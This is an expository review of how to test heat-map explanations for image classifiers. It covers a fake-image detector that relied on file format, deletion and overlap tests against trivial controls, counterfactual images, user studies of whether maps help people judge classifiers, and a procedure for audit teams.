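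The collection held 169,751 real photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test images. The strongest detector reached 0.9999 on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real photographs, not how confident it is. A detector that ranks every fake above every real photograph scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09 here, because about 9% of the test images were fake.

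The real photographs were collected as WebP files and the generated ones as JPEGs. When Kuturin and colleagues saved the generated test images as WebP too, the score fell to 0.7254. To check whether the conversion itself was damaging the images, they ran five public detectors on the same test, and those scores changed by at most 0.07. This is a modest control because the public detectors were weak to begin with, but it supports the explanation that most of the original, nearly perfect score came from recognising the file format.

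To fix this, the researchers converted the generated training images to WebP and trained again. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted test images, but it caught only 24.7% of generated files in their original format, and its median probability of "fake" for those files was 0.0004. It had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion. In a small hand check, it labelled every file that had passed through their converter as fake, including real photographs.

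Putting both classes through the same final conversion was the repair that worked. At the same time, Kuturin and colleagues had also removed 44 hand-designed measurements of pixel patterns that are sensitive to compression. To separate the effects, they trained all four combinations of the two changes three times each. Using the same conversion raised PR-AUC on original files by 0.176 (standard error 0.009). Removing the measurements made no difference on average. The best combination kept them and scored 0.892.

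Even this detector was sensitive to file format. When the researchers saved 3,000 test files in eight different ways, 33% crossed the decision threshold in at least one version. Like a scanner's tint, compression affects the whole image, so an occlusion map would probably have missed it. An auditor who edits photographs, for instance to erase a date stamp, faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The edited and unedited versions should go through identical steps and be saved in the same file format.

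### Whether a map beats one that ignores the model

Kuturin and colleagues then tested the heat maps by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the detector's class score fell, using the same photographs for every map. A map passed if its average fall was larger than that of a random map, with the 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero. They compared 17 maps with the random one, including two other trivial controls, a centred blob and an edge map.

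The answer depended on the detector. An earlier run had used the detector from the first repair, which called 96 of 100 locally edited photographs real. Blurring could hardly change a score that already said "real" so firmly, and none of the 13 maps in that run beat the random map on edited photographs. Two did on fully generated ones, which is about what chance would produce in 26 comparisons. On the final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 of 17 did on 60 generated ones. These are the advantages over the random map on the study's scale, with their intervals:

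| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
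| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
| Centred blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Two of the 17 maps were trivial controls, so the only real methods that failed on edited photographs were Grad-CAM and its variants LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. On generated photographs, standard Grad-CAM did worse than random. The detector is a vision transformer, but Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional layers. Adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer means choosing a layer and rearranging the tokens into a grid, and both choices change the map. These results are therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM on convolutional networks, though Jia and colleagues saw it fail there too.

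Some maps were useless, which an average can hide. One attention-based method returned a blank map for every photograph because the software it ran on supplied no gradients. RISE had the largest advantage on edited photographs, yet only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive values. The deletion test uses only the order in which a map ranks places in the photograph, so a map can pass without showing a moderator anything.

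The study's main weakness is that every result in the table comes from blurring. The occlusion maps also use blur, which gives them an advantage. When the researchers replaced blur with the average colour on the earlier detector, the advantages of their own region-based maps changed from negative to positive, although none of the differences was statistically clear. They did not repeat that check on the final detector. The intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because several edited photographs can share one background and the resampling treated them as independent. All the real photographs came from one marketplace, and no moderator tried the maps. Kuturin and colleagues describe beating a trivial control as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

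### Overlap with the marked region

Other common tests compare a map with a region that a person or an editing tool has marked. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the region. Pixel average precision ranks pixels by their map values and is highest when the pixels inside the region come first. Both tests favour maps that highlight the centre of the image, because people tend to put the subject there.

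In the marketplace study, a centred blob had a pixel average precision of 0.462 on the edited photographs. The best real method, which combined several region-based maps, had 0.466, and occlusion had 0.256. The blob therefore overlapped the edits much better than occlusion did, even though occlusion passed the deletion test and the blob failed it. In the pointing game, the edge map came first with 0.650, ahead of occlusion with 0.605. The combined map beat the blob on 58 photographs with small edits, 0.336 to 0.290, but lost on the 8 with the largest edits, 0.743 to 0.925.

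The marked regions were not entirely reliable either, because they showed where the researchers had asked the tool to make a change. For one generator, a median of 34.5% of the area that changed lay outside them. The researchers also found an error in their own measurements. The detector receives only the central square of a photograph, but the code had stretched each map over the whole frame. Correcting this raised the combined map's pixel average precision from 0.398 to 0.489 on the earlier detector. Many classifiers crop their input in this way, so an auditor should check which part of the photograph the classifier receives before placing a map beside it.

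Even when the marked regions are accurate, overlap measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. On the photographs of manufactured products, the vision transformer's maps overlapped best with the marked defects (0.24, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the other networks' usual maps), but they had the worst deletion area of the four. In a search for shortcuts, a good overlap score can even be a bad sign, because a faithful map that marks the date stamp scores lower.

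### Editing the image until the answer changes

Heat maps show locations, so they are poorly suited to the many cues that have no particular location. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. A counterfactual image is a photograph altered realistically so that the classifier gives a different answer. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps, and one was modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

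For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models that turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also change features that did not affect the classifier's output, so they modified the training so that the models would change only features that move the output in the intended direction. Comparing the two altered versions, rather than the original with one of them, also helps avoid mistaking marks that the generator leaves on every image for features that affect the classifier.

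The researchers kept only pairs whose images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold and had no visible defects. Two dermatologists then examined these pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which image was which. They judged which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma and noted how the two differed. Across thousands of images, they found that the classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and that the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph also affected the answers.

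Two altered images usually differ in several respects, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the classifier's output. If malignant spots are often darker and also often photographed in pinker light, the generator may change the spot's darkness and the lighting together. Discarding the failed pairs leaves a sample of the photographs that were easiest to alter. The method also trains the generator together with the classifier, which requires far more access than sending it images. DeGrave and colleagues could not include some well-known classifiers because the developers declined to share them.

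Counterfactual images are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. If dermatologists notice that the "malignant" versions look pinker, the auditor can shift the colour balance of unaltered photographs by a fixed amount, keep everything else the same and measure the change in the classifier's confidence.

### Which test each claim needs

The table assumes that the auditor has fixed the class, the sample and the measure in advance.

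| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the stamp lowers the confidence in this photograph | Other fills and patch sizes, and the same patches over an empty corner | A clear drop at the stamp every time, and almost none at the empty corner |
| The classifier responds to the stamp itself | Erase only the stamp, add it to images of other classes, and add a dummy mark | The confidence falls, then rises, and the dummy has little effect |
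| The classifier often relies on stamps | The same edits on a random sample from actual use | A share of affected images, with its interval |
| Relying on the stamp causes errors | Accuracy with and without the stamp on the same images | A loss whose interval excludes zero |
| The map ranks places by their effect on the output | Deletion curve with two different fills, compared with noise, a centred blob, an edge map and another image's map | A better result than the best control with both fills |
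| The map reflects what the network has learned | Random weights, on images with more than one thing to mark | The map changes clearly, which is only a minimum requirement |
| This kind of map would reveal a shortcut | Train a similar network with a planted shortcut, and one without | The map marks the shortcut only in the first network |
| The map matches the object | Overlap score, compared with a centred blob and an edge map | A higher score than both, which shows plausibility only |
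| The classifier uses a cue with no fixed place, such as colour balance | Counterfactual images, then a change to that cue alone | The confidence moves in the predicted direction |
| The classifier's accuracy does not come from the file format | Identical final conversion for all classes, and a test on original files | Similar accuracy on both |

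## What people conclude when they are shown heat maps

A faithful heat map can still mislead its reader. Researchers have studied this by showing people heat maps and asking them to predict a classifier's output, tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, or decide whether it has a fault. Many of the participants were paid online workers, so the results may not hold for auditors or doctors.

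### Trust and accuracy

A map can make people trust a classifier more without helping them judge it. Suppose a reader decides whether to accept each of 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, first without maps and then with maps on a similar set:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 72% | 86% |
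| Correct decisions by the reader | 76% | 78% |

With heat maps, the reader trusts the classifier more and makes slightly more correct decisions, but accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 8. The extra errors don't show in the total number of correct decisions because most of the classifier's answers were right to begin with. A study therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

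Several recent studies do not test whether heat maps help people judge if a classifier is right. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate how much each map made them trust the classification, but these ratings do not show whether the trust was deserved. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the parts of an artwork that they thought relevant and then ranked seven maps, which tests how plausible the maps look to people. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a map beside a partly masked image and had to name the object. A map that correctly showed the classifier relying on a watermark would do badly, because a watermark does not help people recognise a horse. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people maps without telling them which object each map was for. This tests whether a map points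 clearly at one object.

### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people learn to predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers on new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map made for the winning class can reveal the answer. Each participant went through three rounds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same experiments, lists five images to study and seven to predict per round.

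The researchers recruited 1,150 online workers and aimed for 30 usable participants in each group. One group saw no maps. Another saw a control map that marks visually striking places without consulting the classifier. The others each saw one kind of real map, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged here over the three rounds:

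| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Maps helped most here, with Grad-CAM adding 21 points and occlusion 13. The second sorted leaves, which is difficult for non-botanists, and the maps added 7 to 10 points. For the ImageNet task, the researchers chose a set of images, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and none of the three kinds of map in the table helped.

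With 30 people giving 21 answers each, the 95% interval for a group's score is about 4 points either way, and wider if some people are consistently better than others. The gains for huskies and wolves are much larger than that. The losses on ImageNet are less certain. "Sparks of Explainability" concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control map lowered people's scores. That seems too strong, since the control group was 3 to 4 points worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

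Colin and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores, such as those from deletion curves, did not predict which maps would help people. The complexity of a map and the difficulty of telling which feature in the marked area mattered were better predictors of failure. A coloured background is easy to name, but if a classifier confuses two similar objects and the map marks the object both times, the reader knows where the evidence is and still can't predict the classifier's next answer.

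### Blurred maps, rainbow maps and helpful examples

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of drawing the same map. One was the usual half-transparent rainbow overlay. The other blurred the unimportant parts of the photograph and left the important parts sharp. The maps were made with a version of RISE, the random-mask method.

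The researchers told 631 online workers that a robot sorts images and sometimes makes mistakes. Each participant saw 150 images and guessed which of two labels the robot had chosen. The robot was wrong on 100 of the 150, far more often than a useful classifier would be. Participants received no feedback. The maps stayed visible while they guessed, unlike in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

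The form of the map made no significant difference. Blurred and rainbow maps improved people's predictions by the same amount when the robot was wrong, and both worsened them when it was right, the rainbow maps perhaps slightly more. The usual faults of rainbow overlays mattered little because the task did not require accurate colours or comparisons between photographs. An auditor who only needs to see which part of an image a map highlights could use either.

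Some participants also saw four example images, two from each category. In the "helpful" groups, the researchers chose examples that would lead a simulated learner to the robot's answer. One group of 66 people saw maps and helpful examples, and another group of 76 saw only the photograph and the two labels:

| Correct predictions | Photograph only | Maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
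| When the robot was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The first column shows what Yang and colleagues call belief projection. People assumed that the robot would see what they saw, so they predicted its correct answers well and its mistakes badly. The effect was stronger for familiar categories. Maps weakened the assumption and made people more willing to expect a mistake, but they still predicted fewer than half of the mistakes.

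The overall gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time, and the rates in the table had stayed the same, people would have predicted 80% of its answers from the photograph alone and about 75% with maps and examples. Maps and examples improve people's predictions overall only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time. The rates come from a set with many difficult categories, so this threshold would differ elsewhere. An auditor can still expect maps to help most on images where errors are common, and to cause needless doubt where errors are rare.

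Examples and maps had different effects. Showing examples made no significant difference overall. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the robot was right, but had no clear advantage when it was wrong. In a separate test, 74 participants preferred helpful examples to random ones only 53% of the time, and to deliberately misleading ones only 64% of the time.

The design has two weaknesses. Each map was for the label the robot had chosen, so people could have used it to guess the answer without learning anything about the robot. The maps also came from a standard ResNet-50, while the robot's answers came from a copy with a different final layer, so the maps may not always have matched the answers.

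### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (2021) reports experiments with nearly 1,000 participants on Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The last two compare parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes. In one task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The explanations increased trust even in wrong answers and were not distinct enough to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

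"HIVE" provides the clearest evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept a mistake. Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite, that maps made people doubt correct answers. One difference is that Yang's participants knew the robot made mistakes and had to predict them, whereas participants in "HIVE" judged explanations supporting an answer. The instructions may therefore matter as much as the map. An auditor who labels a map "why the classifier is right" probably encourages people to agree with the classifier.

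*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises "HIVE" for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which people do very differently, and for showing prototypes in a form that does not match how the classifiers use them. The second criticism does not apply to Grad-CAM. Colin and colleagues also object that simplifying some explanations for participants makes the comparison between methods unfair.

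*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) summarises a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. The paper also cites Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), who found that the maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its answers on new images.

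### Finding a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to an audit. They trained dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut, and asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In about half of the conditions, they warned participants with a list of possible shortcuts. In the others, they left participants to find out for themselves.

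Participants saw one of four things: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, scores from a method called TCAV, or only the classifier's answers. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Healthy classifier, no warning | Healthy classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
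|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifier, and that only TCAV did so among participants who were warned. The ratings are slightly more favourable to the maps than this conclusion suggests. Participants who saw only the classifier's answers gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, meaning they would recommend it, while those shown maps gave it 3 and still gave the healthy one 4. In this study, the maps moved people from approving the faulty classifier to being undecided about it, though the difference was not statistically significant among participants who were warned.

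Expertise might change the result, but the medians can't be used to tell because the table pools all 200 participants. They included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people who had no familiarity with the subject.

In the same work, the researchers also tested the maps alone, and the results suggest why readers struggled. They scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for a visible tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for a blurred background. The maps also marked the tag when the classifier ignored it, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81. A reader who sees colour on a tag therefore can't conclude that the classifier relies on it.

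Maps clearly helped people in the husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, which seems to contradict this. But the classifier's fault there was relying on the background, a large and visible part of the image, and participants saw the same kind of background marked in map after map. They also had to find a rule that predicts the classifier's answers, which is easier to get right than judging whether a classifier deserves to be used.

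Knowing what to look for helps too, although a warning alone was not enough for readers of SmoothGrad maps. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class it is thought to favour. If a hospital tag pushes a classifier towards "pre-puberty", a map for another class, or for an X-ray without the tag, may show nothing unusual.

Researchers still disagree about whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its full title that some explanations may be effective for detecting them. However, it scores explanation methods with a metric, which may detect differences too small for a person to notice.

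Summarising many maps is another way to find an unexpected shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments, such as an animal or the sky, and records the importance of each segment across many images in tables. It reports that the tables reveal shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contain them. An auditor who looks through 20 maps might miss such a shortcut or dismiss the one map that shows it as an oddity.

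### Sketches instead of heat maps

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coloured heat map with a line drawing. The system predicts concepts, such as a raised eyebrow, finds where each one appears in a photograph, and draws a few strokes to emphasise those places. Its main test uses a classifier of facial expressions.

In the largest experiment, 176 online participants saw each picture for between 33 and 167 milliseconds and chose which of six facial expressions it showed. The pictures were photographs, Grad-CAM heat maps without the photograph, photographs with the unimportant parts masked, or three kinds of drawing. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the classifier's answer more often with the new sketches or a simple outline of the face than with the photograph. They matched it least often with heat maps alone. With longer viewing, people recalled which facial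 movements the explanation showed better with the sketches than with any other picture except the original photograph.

A heat map shown without its photograph is a weak baseline for a sketch, because the heat map alone doesn't show the face. The comparison also rewards agreement with the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong. The system adjusts its strokes partly to make the drawing resemble the predicted label, so if the classifier mistakes a surprised face for a happy one, the drawing may look happier than the face does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing process goes beyond the classifier's own workings, and that they did not test whether sketches help people find errors.

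Interviews in the same work show that drawings and maps can both mislead. Ten people without medical training looked at skin lesions with different explanations laid over them. One said that the uneven grey of a masked photograph made the lesion seem to vary in colour, which is a warning sign for melanoma. Another saw a sketch whose strokes cut a lesion in half and thought it might be asymmetrical, which is also a warning sign. Sketches may be useful for explaining an answer to a patient once someone has checked it. In an audit, they add a step between the reader and the classifier, and nobody has yet shown that readers make better decisions with them.

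### How an audit team can read maps

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure for audit teams, but their results suggest several precautions.

1. Before anyone sees a map, the team writes down which parts of the image should matter for each class, which should not, and which shortcuts are plausible. It also states what would count as a fault and fixes the colour limits, since people accept many versions of the same map as a good fit. Writing this down first makes it harder to explain away a surprising map.
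2. The team selects images that contain each suspected shortcut, and adds a random sample to catch what nobody suspected. For judging right and wrong answers, it includes extra errors, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes only five mistakes in 100 images.
3. Someone who will not read the maps mixes in controls, such as noise, edge maps and maps that belong to other images, and removes all labels that show which is which.
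4. Two readers judge every map separately and write down their answers before they talk to each other.
5. The team compares the readers' answers with each other and with the controls, and then tests any suspected shortcut by editing images.

Controls show whether a reader can tell a faulty classifier from a sound one. Suppose a team trains one classifier with a planted shortcut and one without, and shows readers 20 maps from each. A reader who flags 18 maps from the first and 13 from the second often reports a fault where there is none. A reader who flags 15 and 3 catches fewer of the faulty maps but is much more useful, because that reader's flags are better evidence of a fault.

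When readers accept or reject the classifier's answers, each should see half of the images with maps and half without, and the second reader should see the halves swapped. Colin and colleagues warn that people who see the same images first without explanations and then with them can learn from the first round, which can make the maps look more helpful than they are. The audit team then reports how many right and wrong answers each reader accepted, with and without maps.

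Agreement between two readers can arise by chance, especially if most maps look harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of maps on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reader flagged maps at their own rate but at random, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two readers judge 100 maps. Both flag 20, neither flags 60, the first alone flags 15 and the second alone flags 5. They agree on 80% of the maps. Because the first flags 35% and the second 25%, chance agreement would be 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 57.5%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53, which is moderate agreement at best.

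Two readers who agree on most maps may still both be wrong, since they may share the same mistaken idea of what a dog classifier should look at. The 20 maps they disagree on are often the most useful to investigate. Discussion may only show which reader is more persuasive, so the team should settle each case by running the classifier again, for instance with the suspicious mark erased.
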